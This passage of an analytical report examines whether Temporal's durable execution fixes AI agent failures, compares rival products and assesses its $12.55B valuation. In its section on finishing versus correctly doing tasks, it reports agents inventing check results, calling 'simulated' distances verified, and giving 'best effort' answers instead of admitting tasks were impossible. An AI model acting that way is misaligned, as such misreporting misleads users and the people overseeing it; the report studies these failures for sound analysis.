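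Temporal could have fixed only some of the other half of the failures. The category for outside tools includes failures caused by services that were briefly unavailable and by services whose interfaces had changed. Retrying fixes only the first problem, and the study doesn't count the two separately. In a small sample of 50 failures, 17 had a visible fix. Ten of those 17 had an outside cause, and all ten needed a change outside the agent.

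Li and colleagues warn that the two sources may differ because of what people notice and report rather than how often each failure happens. A rejected request produces an error message that a project's maintainers can act on. If a model plans badly, the user is more likely to reword the instructions than to report a bug.

The failures that durable execution handles best are probably also underreported on GitHub. If a company's server loses power while an agent is running, or a service goes down for ten minutes, nobody has a reason to report it to the project that wrote the agent's code. So these records can't be used to determine how often interruptions stop agents in practice.

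The data are also old for a fast-moving field. Most of the GitHub searches ended in May 2025, and the last in August 2025. Li and colleagues later checked their categories against 12 newer papers, published up to September 2026, and 68 of the 69 failures in them fitted an existing category. Agents evidently still fail in familiar ways, but the check doesn't show whether the proportions have changed.

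Shah and colleagues looked more closely at what had gone wrong in the code. They started with 13,602 closed reports and accepted code changes from 40 popular agent projects written in Python, then drew a sample of 385 faults and examined each by hand. These were the most common causes, along with the one that sounds most like an outage:

| Root cause | Share |
|---|---|
| One component produced data in a form the next didn't expect | 28.0% |
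| Other software that the project depends on had changed | 21.9% |
| Components handled the agent's state inconsistently | 14.1% |
| The interface to the model had changed or behaved unexpectedly | 11.6% |
| Errors got lost or lost their details on the way up | 8.0% |
| An outside service's interface had changed | 3.3% |

Nearly all of these faults are in the systems around the model, as Abbas says, but durable execution would have prevented few of them. If a program expects a list and the model supplies a sentence, a retry with the same sentence will fail too. Durable execution would also not have fixed one of the faults in managing state, though that category sounds closer to Temporal's speciality. Different parts of a framework called Letta built the agent's state with different fields, and later steps crashed when they looked for the missing ones. Temporal would have saved and restored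 the state with the same fields missing.

The sample is also skewed towards this kind of fault. About 61% of it came from frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, and only 37 of the 385 faults came from finished applications. Bug reports about a library naturally concern its code more than the judgement of any model connected to it.

Shah and colleagues then surveyed 145 people who work with agents. About 84% said the categories covered the faults they had encountered. One of the others identified a gap, saying many failures were "cases where the LLM output looks correct but is logically wrong".

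### What failed runs contain

Wang and colleagues studied complete records of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems and traced each failure to the earliest mistake that led to it. In 42% of the runs, that mistake was a wrong decision by an agent that had the information it needed. In another 26%, an agent invented something, such as a fact or the result of a check it never made. Only eight runs first went wrong because of a faulty interface or a problem in the outside environment.

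The paper also found that restoring the agent's state to the moment before the mistake would have been enough in 35 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated the mistake. In the remaining four, the mistake had spread to information that several agents shared.

Automatic recovery would have helped less than the figure of 35 suggests. After a crash, Temporal restores the latest state, including any mistakes in it. To return to an earlier state, someone has to notice the mistake, choose an earlier point and reset the run. Wang and colleagues listed the safeguards that could have both detected and corrected each failure, and they included checkpoints for only one run.

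Replay can preserve a bad plan. When a Temporal workflow resumes after a crash, it reuses the recorded plan, whereas an agent that starts over asks the model for a new one, which may be better. Customers usually want the recorded plan, since most plans are worth keeping and new ones cost money.

These results also have limits. The runs came from two collections that other researchers published in 2025, so the models in them are old. The tasks were questions and programming problems in isolated test environments, where a crash could do little damage. Despite the paper's title, most runs were short, with a median of 33 steps in one of the two main groups and 9 in the other. A language model did the classification, and no person has checked a sample of its work. The study is therefore better evidence about what goes wrong when nothing crashes than about how common bad decisions are relative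 to crashes.

An earlier study of coding agents also attributed most failures to flawed reasoning. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined 150 software issues that at least one of three tools had failed to fix, and attributed about 65% of the failures to reasoning, 25% to missing knowledge and 10% to trouble with the computing environment. All three tools used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since surpassed, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

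As a remedy, Liu and colleagues added a second agent, using the same model, to review the first one's work. Together they fixed 24 of 108 issues that the first agent had failed on alone, while a newer model working alone fixed seven. Changing the system around the model helped more than changing the model, which is close to what Abbas claims, but that change was a review of the agent's decisions, not durable execution.

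None of these studies measures how often each cause stops agents that companies use daily. Bug reports mostly cover faults that a programmer can see and fix, while test runs mostly show errors that occur even when the equipment works. Abbas is probably right that the surrounding systems cause many failures, but the evidence doesn't support his claim that models don't.

### Finishing a task and doing it correctly

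Temporal marks an activity as completed when its code returns a result without an error, and a workflow as completed when its code reaches the end. Neither status depends on whether the result is correct, so if an agent books a flight for the wrong date, Temporal still marks the booking activity as completed.

Agents often fail by producing a wrong output, as they did in 72 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues examined. The other 23 ended with no answer. In some runs, an agent called a tool with a placeholder instead of a real access key or file path, and the tool reported success. In another, an agent assigned to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Temporal's event history would have recorded each of these steps as a success.

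Agents may also invent an answer when a task can't be done. Some of the purchasing tasks in Lu and colleagues' test had requirements that no combination of products could meet. Most responses to these tasks offered a "best effort" solution instead of saying so. A company that acted on such a response would have bought products that didn't meet its needs, even though the run had finished without an error.

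A false belief can mislead an agent and also keep it running. In a run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited for a reply. It was still waiting 81 turns later, when the run ended. Durable execution would have restored the agent's state after each crash, but the agent would have gone on waiting under the wrong account name.

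On 18 September, a few days after Temporal announced its latest round, Bishop (2026), in *Inside Temporal’s journey to a $12.55B valuation*, reported a conversation with the founders about what their technology "can and can't do about agents that go off the rails". Dina summarized the company's pitch at the time as the claim that agents break in production and Temporal's software keeps them running. This claim is more modest than Abbas's statement in February and easier to defend, because it can be true even when an agent makes mistakes.

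### Logs, approvals and cancellation

Temporal can help people catch an agent's mistakes, most obviously through its event history, though it can't detect them itself. An engineer can see what the model requested, what each tool returned and in what order, without writing code to record it. Temporal lists tracing an agent's steps and failures among the main reasons customers use the product. Respondents to Shah and colleagues' survey wanted this kind of record, and one complained that an agent's intermediate steps were hard to see.

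Finding the mistake in the record can still take a lot of work. In the larger of the two collections of runs that Wang and colleagues used, the first mistake typically came about a fifth of the way through a run, long before anything visibly failed. The step they picked as the point where a run went wrong matched the earlier human label in only 40 of 88 cases, partly because they and the earlier labelers were looking for slightly different things. Once an engineer has found the step, a reset can return the run to a point just before it. If the task's wording or a rule in the code caused the mistake, the engineer has to change that too.

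A record also does no good during the run unless someone reads it. In 68 of the 95 failed runs, the record contained something that contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. Wang and colleagues therefore asked which safeguards could have both seen each error and reached it:

| Safeguard | Failed runs it could have reached, out of 95 |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence | 70 |
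| A precise statement of the task, fixed at the start | 64 |
| Checking beliefs against the outside environment before acting | 41 |
| A rule that stops runs that are making no progress | 38 |
| A record of where each stored fact came from | 36 |
| Review by a person | 31 |

These are judgements about what might have worked, since nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place. A developer can build any of these safeguards on Temporal. For example, a judge can be an activity that reads the agent's work before the workflow continues. Temporal ensures the check runs even if a worker crashes, but the developer has to write it and choose what it examines. A careless check adds little, and in 44 of the failed runs, some form of verification approved incorrect work.

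Unlike a log, human approval can stop a payment or an email before it does any harm. Temporal cites the payroll company ADP as a customer that keeps people involved in its agents' work. But the approver needs enough information to judge the request. A manager who sees only "Pay $400 for this flight?" can't tell that the agent has misread the date of the meeting. Asking for approval at every step would solve little, because people who have to approve hundreds of harmless requests soon stop reading them.

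Approvals can also fail through neglect. In a survey by Shah and colleagues, one practitioner described workflows that got stuck because the software never triggered the step after an approval. Temporal keeps the request open through a crash, but the developer still has to decide whom to remind and what happens if nobody answers. For some actions, a fixed limit on what the agent may do is more practical than asking for approval each time. Recovery doesn't provide such limits, which are closer to the authorization work Temporal hired the Oso team to do.

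Agents that fail to stop need another kind of limit. Another practitioner in the survey described agents that had solved their task but kept calling services until they reached the services' usage limits. Durable execution can make this more expensive. A machine restart ends a faulty loop in an ordinary program, but on Temporal the loop continues on another worker. Developers can prevent this by capping an agent's steps, running time or spending.

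Stopping a loop is easier than correcting the false assumption that caused it. A problem was flagged in 29 of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, often by the coordinating agent's own loop check. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the false assumption, so it ended up in the same loop. Having a person cancel the run and correct the instructions may then save more time than another automatic attempt.

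Temporal offers two ways to stop a run. Cancellation sends a request to the workflow, whose code can clean up first, for example by releasing a seat the agent has reserved. Termination ends the run immediately, without cleanup. An activity already in progress normally receives a cancellation only when it sends a heartbeat, so a tool call without heartbeats may finish after someone has cancelled the run. Neither method reverses what the agent has already done, and a person has to decide which of its completed actions were mistakes.

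## What can customers use instead of Temporal?

Customers can run Temporal's free server themselves, buy a rival product, use a feature of their cloud platform or write their own engine. Most of these options recover from a crash much as Temporal Cloud does, by rerunning the code and reusing the saved results of finished steps. They differ mainly in where they store those results and who maintains that storage.

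### Separate servers

Self-hosting is the closest substitute for Temporal Cloud, but the customer has to operate, upgrade and expand the server and its database.

Airbnb decided against a separate workflow server for its most important services. *Skipper*, an April 2026 engineering post by Gamba and Sergiyenko, explains that if the server went down, no service that relied on it could start or continue a workflow. Temporal Cloud carries the same risk, although Temporal's staff have to fix the outage.

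Restate, an independent product, also uses a separate server, but a simpler one. Restate describes it as a single program that sits in front of the customer's services and passes requests to them, and it needs no other database. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, reports that Restate now automates a whole business process at an insurer and the team hasn't had to write its own recovery code. Thoughtworks thinks Restate and Temporal fill the same role and gave both its "Trial" rating in November 2026.

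Restate's server has a stricter licence than Temporal's. Customers may run it themselves, but other companies may not offer it as a managed service. A customer who disliked Restate's prices could therefore self-host but couldn't switch to a cheaper host, whereas Temporal's MIT licence permits both.

Inngest, another independent product, saves the result of each step and normally continues straight to the next. It starts the function again only after a wait or a failure, according to Inngest's *Durable Workflows*. Customers can host Inngest themselves as a single program with built-in storage.

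### Libraries that use the application's database

DBOS makes an open-source library that saves a workflow's progress in Postgres, a free and widely used database. An application that already uses Postgres needs no new server. DBOS says each workflow adds two database writes, one for its input and one for its final result, plus one for each step. Like Temporal, the library recovers from a crash by replaying the workflow.

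DBOS's *Postgres is All You Need for Durable Workflows* argues against a central server. The application's own machines can pick up work from a shared table, and Postgres can lock each entry so that only one machine takes it.

But a library can't detect that its own process has died. An application on one machine finds its unfinished workflows when it restarts. With several machines, a person or another program has to get a healthy machine to take over the workflows. DBOS sells a service called Conductor that does this. Conductor doesn't run the workflows, so they continue if it is unavailable.

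Airbnb built a similar library, Skipper, for services written in Java and Kotlin. Skipper runs steps inside the service and saves their results in batches to whatever database the service already has. This avoids contacting a separate server after every step, but a crash can lose results that haven't been saved yet. Skipper also keeps only the current state and the results of actions, which leaves less to audit than Temporal's event history.

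By the time of the post, Skipper had been in use for more than a year and had over 15 uses, including insurance claims and payments. Airbnb is releasing it under the Apache 2.0 licence, but in August 2026 its site still had placeholder installation details pending the first public release. According to the sample code in Airbnb's *Durable execution, embedded in your service*, a customer is "charged once", even if the workflow resumes later. But Gamba and Sergiyenko warn that an action can run again if a crash comes before its checkpoint.

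### Features of cloud platforms

AWS launched durable functions in December 2025 as part of Lambda, its service for running code on demand. Lambda keeps the log of finished steps and runs the code again when needed, so customers don't have to manage a server. At launch, the feature supported JavaScript, TypeScript and Python in one American region. AWS added Java in April 2026 and C# in July, and its documentation now lists Go and Rust too. Customers can also write their own library for any other language Lambda runs and check it with AWS's published tests.

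Pydantic, which makes tools for building agents, warns that without this feature, Lambda can issue a second refund when it retries a failed agent.

Microsoft's Durable Functions has offered a similar service for years. Cloudflare, which runs websites and applications on a worldwide network, made its Workflows product generally available in April 2025. Workflows automatically saves whatever each step returns. Since May 2026, it has also been able to run code loaded while an application is running, which could be useful when an agent writes the code.

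Vercel released Workflows in beta in October 2025 and made it generally available on 16 April 2026. Developers mark ordinary functions as workflows or steps, and each run stays on the version of the code it started with. According to Vercel's *A new programming model for durable execution*, a step can carry 50 MB of data, compared with 2 MB on Temporal Cloud, and a whole run can carry 2 GB, compared with 50 MB. The higher limits would most benefit agents that handle video or images.

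Vercel's library is open source and can also run on a customer's own Postgres database, so customers can leave Vercel's hosting without rewriting their workflows. In October 2026, Vercel released software that makes existing coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, resumable.

### Checkpoints in agent frameworks

Developers who build agents with LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, may already have a basic form of recovery. LangGraph can save a snapshot of the agent's state at each step and restart from the latest one, but how well this works depends on the settings the developer chooses. LangChain warns that snapshots held in memory disappear when the process restarts, and recommends Postgres for production. In one mode, LangGraph saves only when a run ends or pauses for human input, so a crash mid-run loses any progress since the last save.

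van Dongen (2026), in *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency*, argues that snapshots solve only a small part of the problem. Suppose a tool calls a service, sends an email and then crashes before writing to a database. The latest snapshot is from before the tool started, so the restarted agent sends the email again. Something also has to notice the crash and restart the agent, and the agent may restart on newer code. In van Dongen's example, a fraud tool changes its scale from 0–10 to 0–100 while an agent waits for approval. The agent then reads an old score of 10, the highest possible risk, as nearly safe.

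van Dongen wrote this for Restate, which sells the remedy, and the email example isn't unique to snapshots. A Temporal activity that contained all three actions would repeat them too. But Khan's independent tests also found that LangGraph repeated finished work after a crash. For an agent that only reads and writes text, some repetition may be acceptable, since even occasional checkpoints avoid most of the cost of starting over. Customers can also run LangGraph on Temporal and use both.

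### The designs compared

| Design | Where progress is stored | How it recovers | What the customer runs | What ties the customer to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal, self-hosted | A database behind the Temporal server | Replays the code | Server, database and workers | Workflow code written for Temporal |
| Restate, self-hosted | The Restate server | Replays the code | Server and services | Restate's library, and a licence that rules out rival hosts |
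| DBOS | The application's Postgres database | Replays the code | The application and Postgres | DBOS's library, and Conductor for automatic recovery across machines |
| Skipper | The service's existing database | Replays the code | The service | Java or Kotlin, and Skipper's library |
| AWS durable functions | Lambda | Replays the code | Nothing beyond the function's code | AWS's library and Lambda |
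| Vercel Workflows | Vercel, or storage the customer chooses | Replays the code | Nothing on Vercel, or the chosen storage elsewhere | Vercel's library |
| LangGraph checkpoints | A database the developer chooses | Restarts from a snapshot | The agent, the database and a way to restart runs | An agent built as a LangGraph graph |

DBOS reports 20,000 workflows or steps a second on one 16-processor Postgres server, and Airbnb reports a peak of 10,000 workflows a second for Skipper. These figures don't show which design is best, because each company measured its own product on its own equipment, with different workloads.

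Few customers need such speeds for agents. Cursor runs 50 million Temporal actions a day, an average of about 580 a second, though its peak rate must be much higher.

### One agent in three designs

*Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a manufacturer stocked with parts. It collects quotes, chooses a supplier, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and tracks it for three weeks until the goods arrive. Suppose the agent saves its progress after each step, and the machine running it fails just after the supplier accepts the order but before the agent has saved the confirmation.

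On Temporal, the server waits for the order activity to time out, then gives it to another worker, which sends the order again.

With DBOS, the agent runs inside the manufacturer's purchasing application and writes to the database seven times during the job. DBOS's paid extension can unload the agent during the long waits. When the machine fails, Conductor detects the lost connection and directs another machine to recover the run. That machine reads the quotes, the choice and the approval from Postgres, finds no confirmation and sends the order again.

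AWS Lambda stops the function while it waits for the manager's answer, and the manufacturer doesn't pay for computing time during the wait. When the manager answers, Lambda runs the function again from the first line, using the saved quotes and choice of supplier. It does the same after the failure, but with the default settings it also sends the order again.

In the AWS version, the developer would have to raise the time limit, because this agent would otherwise time out before the manager replied. According to AWS's *Basic concepts*, the default limit for a durable function is 24 hours and the maximum is 366 days. Depot, a software company that uses durable functions, also ran into a limit of 256 KB on each saved result, so long quotes would have to be stored separately.

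In all three designs, the supplier may receive two orders unless it recognises an idempotency key. A library such as DBOS can have an advantage when a step changes only the application's own data, for example by adding the delivered parts to the stock records. If the application saves that change and the checkpoint in one database transaction, a crash can't leave one saved without the other.

The designs also differ in which outages would stop the agent. With Temporal, the agent would stop if the Temporal server went down, even if the purchasing application were still working. The DBOS version would stop if Postgres went down, but the purchasing application probably would too, which is why Airbnb prefers to reuse a service's existing database. Van Dongen objects that a single Postgres server then becomes the weak point, and that running several to guard against this takes skill.

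### The cost of leaving Temporal

A customer can't move a half-finished run to AWS or DBOS by copying its event history, because the history matches the commands of Temporal's libraries. The simplest way to leave is to start new runs on the other system and let the old ones finish on Temporal. A shop whose orders take an hour could do this in a day. A company with year-long subscriptions would have to keep both systems for up to a year, or extract each subscription's data and use it to start a new run on the other system. Extracting the data is easier for workflows that use Continue-as-New, since their developers have already decided which data a new run needs.

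AI agents may therefore be easier to move off Temporal than older kinds of work. Cursor's workflows are short and its conversations are stored separately, so it could probably send new tasks to another system and finish the old ones fairly soon.

The customer also has to rewrite its workflow code, test it and learn to operate the new system. Activities are mostly ordinary code and should need fewer changes. Switching might be a small job for a company with one agent loop, but OpenAI has more than 1,000 types of workflow.

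The available examples suggest that some companies can switch quickly. Replit moved from its own recovery code to Temporal in a couple of weeks. Durable, which builds websites for small businesses, replaced its self-hosted infrastructure with Vercel Workflows, using more than 160 workflow and step markers in 75 files. Suppliers published both stories to promote their products. Neither example shows how much work it takes to leave Temporal, because Replit was adopting it and Vercel doesn't identify the software Durable used before.

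Temporal's open licence may make customers more willing to adopt the software. Software Engineering Daily's *Temporal and Durable Execution for AI Agents* (2026), an interview with Fateev, presents open source as "central to its moat", or lasting advantage over competitors. That argument is plausible for companies that would refuse to build important systems on software only one supplier could run.

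### Competition from the large platforms

A company that already uses AWS can try durable functions without signing a new contract or sending data to another supplier. AWS can also connect durable functions to the rest of its platform, as it did with Step Functions, its older service for coordinating jobs. Step Functions links more than 220 AWS services, and customers can now give it to an agent as a tool.

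Vercel's early figures suggest that bundling attracts customers. The company reported more than 1,500 customers and 100 million runs in about six months of beta testing. Those runs averaged about five steps each, so many were probably simple jobs whose developers might never have set up Temporal.

Temporal's main answer is that its customers can run workers on any cloud or on their own servers, and write them in several languages. AWS's durable functions work only in Lambda and can't call functions in another AWS account, which could be awkward for a large company that gives each department its own account. Gamba and Sergiyenko accept that a separate server may suit teams that use several languages or coordinate work across services.

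Temporal's advantage in language support is shrinking, at least over AWS, which added Java, C#, Go and Rust within a year of launch. Temporal still has that advantage over Skipper, and over Vercel, whose Python library was in beta when Workflows became generally available.

Temporal has always had bundled competitors, and it grew even though Amazon had sold SWF since 2012 and Microsoft had its own product. That record is less reassuring now, because developers disliked using SWF, while Amazon's durable functions let them write ordinary code much as Temporal does. *The biggest re:Invent 2025 serverless announcements*, by an AWS specialist, picked durable functions as the favourite launch of Amazon's yearly conference and compared their replay to Restate's.

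AWS is also a sales channel for Temporal. SiliconANGLE's *Temporal's durable execution platform partners with AWS* (2026) covers their partnership on AWS Marketplace, an online shop for business software. AWS can earn money when Temporal's customers run their workers on AWS machines, so it has less reason to drive Temporal out than a company that sold only durable execution would have.

### Building an engine with AI's help

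AI coding tools could weaken Temporal's position by making it cheaper to switch products or build a replacement. An agent can translate workflow code from one library to another and write tests for the result. Vercel already supplies instructions that teach coding agents to use its product, along with commands for inspecting failed runs. AWS's published tests for new libraries could also help, because a coding agent can use them to check its work.

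The core of a durable execution engine is also fairly small. A developer on morling.dev built one called Persistasaurus on SQLite, a database that runs inside an application.

A company needs much more than that before it can trust an engine with payments. Before Skipper, several teams at Airbnb had built their own engines, and Gamba and Sergiyenko report that each was expensive and "re-discovered the same edge cases". Even with Skipper, changing a workflow while runs are open still causes the most difficulty. At a Temporal workshop summarized by AI Engineer, a conference organizer, Davis cited a start-up's estimate that its engineers spent 25% of their time on business logic with a home-built system and 75% after moving to Temporal Cloud. This is weak evidence because Davis works for Temporal and didn't name the start-up, but it fits Airbnb's account.

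Coding agents can shorten the work of building a replacement for Temporal, but a year-long subscription still takes a year to run, and the company is still responsible for any duplicate payments its new engine makes. The agents therefore threaten Temporal most where runs are short and mistakes are easy to reverse. They also make Temporal easier to adopt, because they can move a company's old queues and tables onto it.

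## Does Temporal's business support a $12.55 billion valuation?

Temporal's business supports the valuation only if its revenue keeps growing quickly for several years. In September 2026 it was taking in about $250 million a year, so investors paid about $50 for each dollar of annual revenue. If investors five years from now pay only $10, revenue must grow fivefold for the company to keep its current value. Temporal has been growing much faster than that, tripling its revenue in the past year. But it hasn't published its profits or the share of its revenue that comes from OpenAI, reportedly its biggest customer.

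### What customers pay

Temporal Cloud's basic plan has no monthly fee. Customers pay for actions, storage and support. Starting a workflow, starting or retrying an activity, starting a timer, and sending a message to a running workflow each count as one action. Heartbeats also count if they reach the server. Replay is free because it happens on the customer's workers.

The price per action falls as a customer uses more in a month. Temporal listed these prices in autumn 2026:

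| Actions in a month | Price per million |
|---|---|
| First 5 million | $50 |
| Next 5 million | $45 |
| Next 10 million | $40 |
| Next 30 million | $35 |
| Next 50 million | $30 |
| Next 100 million | $25 |
| Above 200 million | Negotiated |

Temporal charges 4.2 cents an hour to store a gigabyte of event history while a run is open and about 0.1 cents an hour after it closes. Basic support adds 10% to the bill.

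Suppose an agent makes 100 model calls and 100 tool calls, five of which fail once. One tool call runs software tests for 20 minutes and sends a heartbeat every 24 seconds. Near the end, the agent sets a reminder and waits two days for a manager's approval. The conversation grows by 5 KB with each model call, and every call records all of it again, so the history reaches about 25 MB. At the highest price per action, the run costs 9 cents:

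| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow start | 1 action | Under 0.01 cents |
| Activities and retries | 205 actions | 1.0 cents |
| Heartbeats | 50 actions | 0.25 cents |
| Reminder and approval message | 2 actions | 0.01 cents |
| Storage during the two-day wait | 1.2 gigabyte-hours | 5.0 cents |
| Storage for 30 days afterwards | 18 gigabyte-hours | 1.9 cents |
| Support | 10% of the above | 0.8 cents |
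| **Total** | | **9.0 cents** |

Temporal's charge is small compared with the cost of the model. In Temporal's tutorial, the research agent's model calls had cost a few dollars after three steps. A customer is unlikely to drop Temporal to save 9 cents on a run like that, so Temporal has some room to raise prices. But it also collects only a small part of what customers spend on agents.

Storage costs about five times as much as the actions in this example, mainly because the history contains many copies of the conversation. If the customer kept the conversation elsewhere, as Cursor does, and the history shrank to 1 MB, the run would cost less than 2 cents. A company with 30,000 such runs a month could cut its Temporal bill from about $2,700 to about $500, though it would have to pay for the other storage. Customers can also save by combining short steps into one activity, and Temporal's more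 expensive support plans include help with reducing usage.

The Business plan costs $500 a month or 10% of usage, whichever is greater, and offers faster support. Customers pay double for actions and storage if they keep a second copy of their workflows ready to take over in an outage. Customers who commit to a minimum annual spend for one to three years get a discount.

Temporal's price changes help very small customers. In an example from Temporal's announcement of an earlier price change, a customer using 1.5 million actions a month and a modest amount of storage was paying $260.60, including a $200 minimum support fee. The same usage costs about $111 on the current basic plan. But a customer using 100 million actions a month would now pay about $3,770 before storage, compared with $2,750 at the old flat price of $25 per million.

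### Revenue run rate

Temporal announced these figures with the September round. As a private company, it doesn't have to publish audited accounts.

| Measure | September 2026 | A year earlier, by calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue run rate | Over $250 million, up more than 200% | About $83 million |
| Net dollar retention | Above 200% | – |
| Billable actions in August | 1.9 trillion, up more than 350% | About 420 billion |
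| Paying customers | Over 4,300, up 139% | About 1,800 |

A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that a company can calculate it from a quarter, a month or even a single day. Temporal hasn't said which period it used. If it used a month, revenue that month was about $21 million, and an unusually busy month would have inflated the result.

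Because Temporal is growing so fast, its run rate is also much higher than its revenue over the past year. If monthly revenue rose steadily from $7 million to $21 million, the company took in about $160 million over those 12 months. The valuation is nearly 80 times that amount.

Growth has probably slowed since February, when GeekWire reported that revenue had risen more than 380% in a year. A 380% rise nearly quintuples revenue, while a 200% rise triples it. Percentage growth normally slows as a company gets bigger, and Temporal is adding more revenue in dollars than before. The Next Web's *Temporal is in talks to raise $500mn at a $12bn valuation* (2026) puts Temporal's annual recurring revenue in February at over $100 million. If revenue had quintupled to reach that level, Temporal had added about $80 million in a year, compared with about $167 million in the year to September.

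These figures are too rough to measure the slowdown precisely. If the run rate was $83 million in September 2025 and $100 million in February 2026, it grew by only 20% in five months and then by 150% in the next seven. More likely, the February run rate was well above $100 million. The February and September figures may also measure slightly different things, since recurring revenue normally excludes one-off payments.

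### Customers and retention

Dividing $250 million by 4,300 customers gives an average of about $58,000 a year, but few customers probably spend close to that. A customer would have to run the 9-cent agent about 640,000 times a year to spend $58,000, even before volume discounts. A company the size of OpenAI could easily spend many times as much. Since the basic plan has no minimum, a developer who spends $5 a month may count as a paying customer.

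Temporal seems to have changed how it counts customers. If its 4,300 paying customers are 139% more than a year earlier, it had about 1,800 in September 2025. But it had already reported more than 2,500 Temporal Cloud customers in March 2025. It is unlikely to have lost 700 customers while its revenue was growing quickly. The older number probably included customers who weren't paying yet, such as those using free credits, so comparing it with the 4,300 would understate growth.

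Net dollar retention is what last year's customers spend now, as a percentage of what they spent then. It excludes new customers, so a figure above 200% means existing customers more than doubled their spending. Temporal's was 184% in March 2025.

One customer can account for most of that growth. Suppose ten customers each paid $10,000 last year. If nine still pay the same and the tenth now pays $110,000, retention is 200%. It would also be 200% if five of the nine had left and the tenth paid $160,000. So a high figure doesn't prove that most customers are spending more, or even staying.

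Retention and revenue growth give a rough breakdown of Temporal's revenue. If last year's customers doubled their spending, they now pay about $167 million of the $250 million. That leaves about $83 million from roughly 2,500 newer customers, or $33,000 each, compared with $93,000 for the older ones. So at least two-thirds of revenue comes from last year's customers. The valuation depends more on whether larger customers keep increasing their spending than on recruiting many small ones.

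### Actions and the price of each one

If August was a typical month, Temporal earns about $11 per million actions. That includes storage and support, so the price of the actions alone is lower. Actions grew 4.5-fold in a year while revenue tripled, so revenue per million actions fell by about a third, from roughly $16.

The average of $11 per million most likely reflects volume discounts negotiated by large customers, since no published price is below $25. In an older Temporal price list, prices for customers who paid in advance fell in stages from $23.25 per million actions to $5.90 as volume rose. At those rates, a customer that used 30 billion actions a month in a single namespace (a separate area of its account) would have paid about $11.70 per million on average.

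By that measure, even a well-known agent company can be a small customer. Cursor's 50 million actions a day come to about 1.6 billion a month, less than 0.1% of August's total. At $11 per million, Cursor would pay Temporal about $200,000 a year. Temporal would need more than 1,200 customers with Cursor's usage to bring in $250 million, so most of the volume must come from a few much larger customers or from a great many others.

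Temporal's falling revenue per action wouldn't reduce its gross margin if the cost of handling an action fell just as fast. But the company has to keep handling more actions to make up for the lower price.

Billable actions also don't measure useful work. An order that Temporal keeps retrying with an invalid card number adds about 860 actions to the total and about 4 cents to the bill each day. Some options add billable actions without the customer doing more work. For example, turning on fair sharing of workers between tasks adds 10%. Keeping a second copy of workflows doubles the charge, and Temporal hasn't said whether the 1.9 trillion includes those copies.

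Even so, the growth is too large to come from billing rules alone. In February, Temporal reported that Temporal Cloud had handled 9.1 trillion actions since it opened. In August alone, it handled about a fifth of that number, an average of 700,000 actions a second.

### Fifty times revenue

Temporal's $12.55 billion valuation is about 50 times its run rate. Investors often use this ratio, the revenue multiple, to value young companies with little or no profit. February's $5 billion valuation was also about 50 times the $100 million of recurring revenue that Temporal had reported, so revenue growth could explain the increase since then without investors having become more optimistic. But if February's revenue was really closer to $130 million, the multiple was only 38, and investors in September paid about 30% more for each dollar of revenue.

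Multiples usually fall as growth slows, because much of a high price is payment for future growth. Suppose investors value Temporal at 10 times its revenue in five years. That would still be a high price, equal to 40 times its annual profit if it had a 25% profit margin.

To multiply its value by *k* in five years, Temporal needs annual revenue growth of (*kV*/*mR*)^(1/5) − 1, where *V* is today's value, *R* is today's revenue and *m* is the future multiple of revenue. If *m* is 10, keeping today's value requires about $1.26 billion of revenue, or 38% growth a year, but investors who bought at today's price would make nothing. To triple their money, a return of about 25% a year, Temporal needs nearly $3.8 billion of revenue, or 72% growth a year.

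The future multiple makes a large difference:

| Revenue multiple after five years | Annual growth to keep today's value | Annual growth to triple it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 98% |
| 10 | 38% | 72% |
| 20 | 20% | 50% |

These cases assume that Temporal issues no new shares. If the number of shares rose by 3% a year, for example because the company paid staff partly in shares, the figures in the middle row would become 42% and 77%.

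Growth is also unlikely to stay the same from year to year. A company that is tripling its revenue will probably grow fastest at the start, so two paths that slow down are more realistic:

| Growth in each of the five years | Revenue in year five | Value at 10 times revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 50%, 35%, 25%, 20% | $1.4 billion | $13.7 billion |
| 150%, 100%, 60%, 40%, 30% | $3.6 billion | $36.4 billion |

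On the first path, growth drops sharply next year and keeps falling, but the company still ends up worth slightly more than $12.55 billion. On the second, growth also slows every year, but investors nearly triple their money. The next two years therefore matter most. If revenue reaches $1.25 billion by late 2028, as it does on the second path, Temporal will already justify today's valuation at 10 times revenue.

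Even at the lower target, Temporal would be much larger than some established companies that also sell a paid version of open-source software. Grafana Labs (2026), whose software monitors other computer systems, reported annual recurring revenue of well over $600 million and more than 10,000 customers. That is about $60,000 per customer, close to Temporal's average. Temporal would need about twice Grafana's revenue to keep its present value and about six times Grafana's revenue to triple it. At 50 times revenue, Grafana would be worth $30 billion.

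Most of Temporal's growth has to come from customers paying more or from companies that don't use Temporal yet, because signing up the companies that already use its free software wouldn't be enough. *Founders Who Built Until the World Was Ready*, a post by Madrona, one of Temporal's early investors, reports that more than 11,000 organizations use Temporal. If every one of them paid the current average, revenue would be about $640 million, half of what the lower target requires.

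Larger bills require much more usage. At $11 per million actions, reaching the higher target would take about 15 times August's volume, or 30 times if revenue per action halved over the five years.

### The investors' case

Temporal's investors argue that agents will provide this usage. a16z wrote in February that the execution layer beneath agents becomes "indispensable" as they work for longer and do more important jobs. An agent that runs for 20 hours makes far more model and tool calls than one that runs for 20 minutes, and each call is a billable action. It also loses more work in a crash, so the customer has more reason to pay for recovery. Temporal can earn more as agents improve without having to guess which model or agent company will win.

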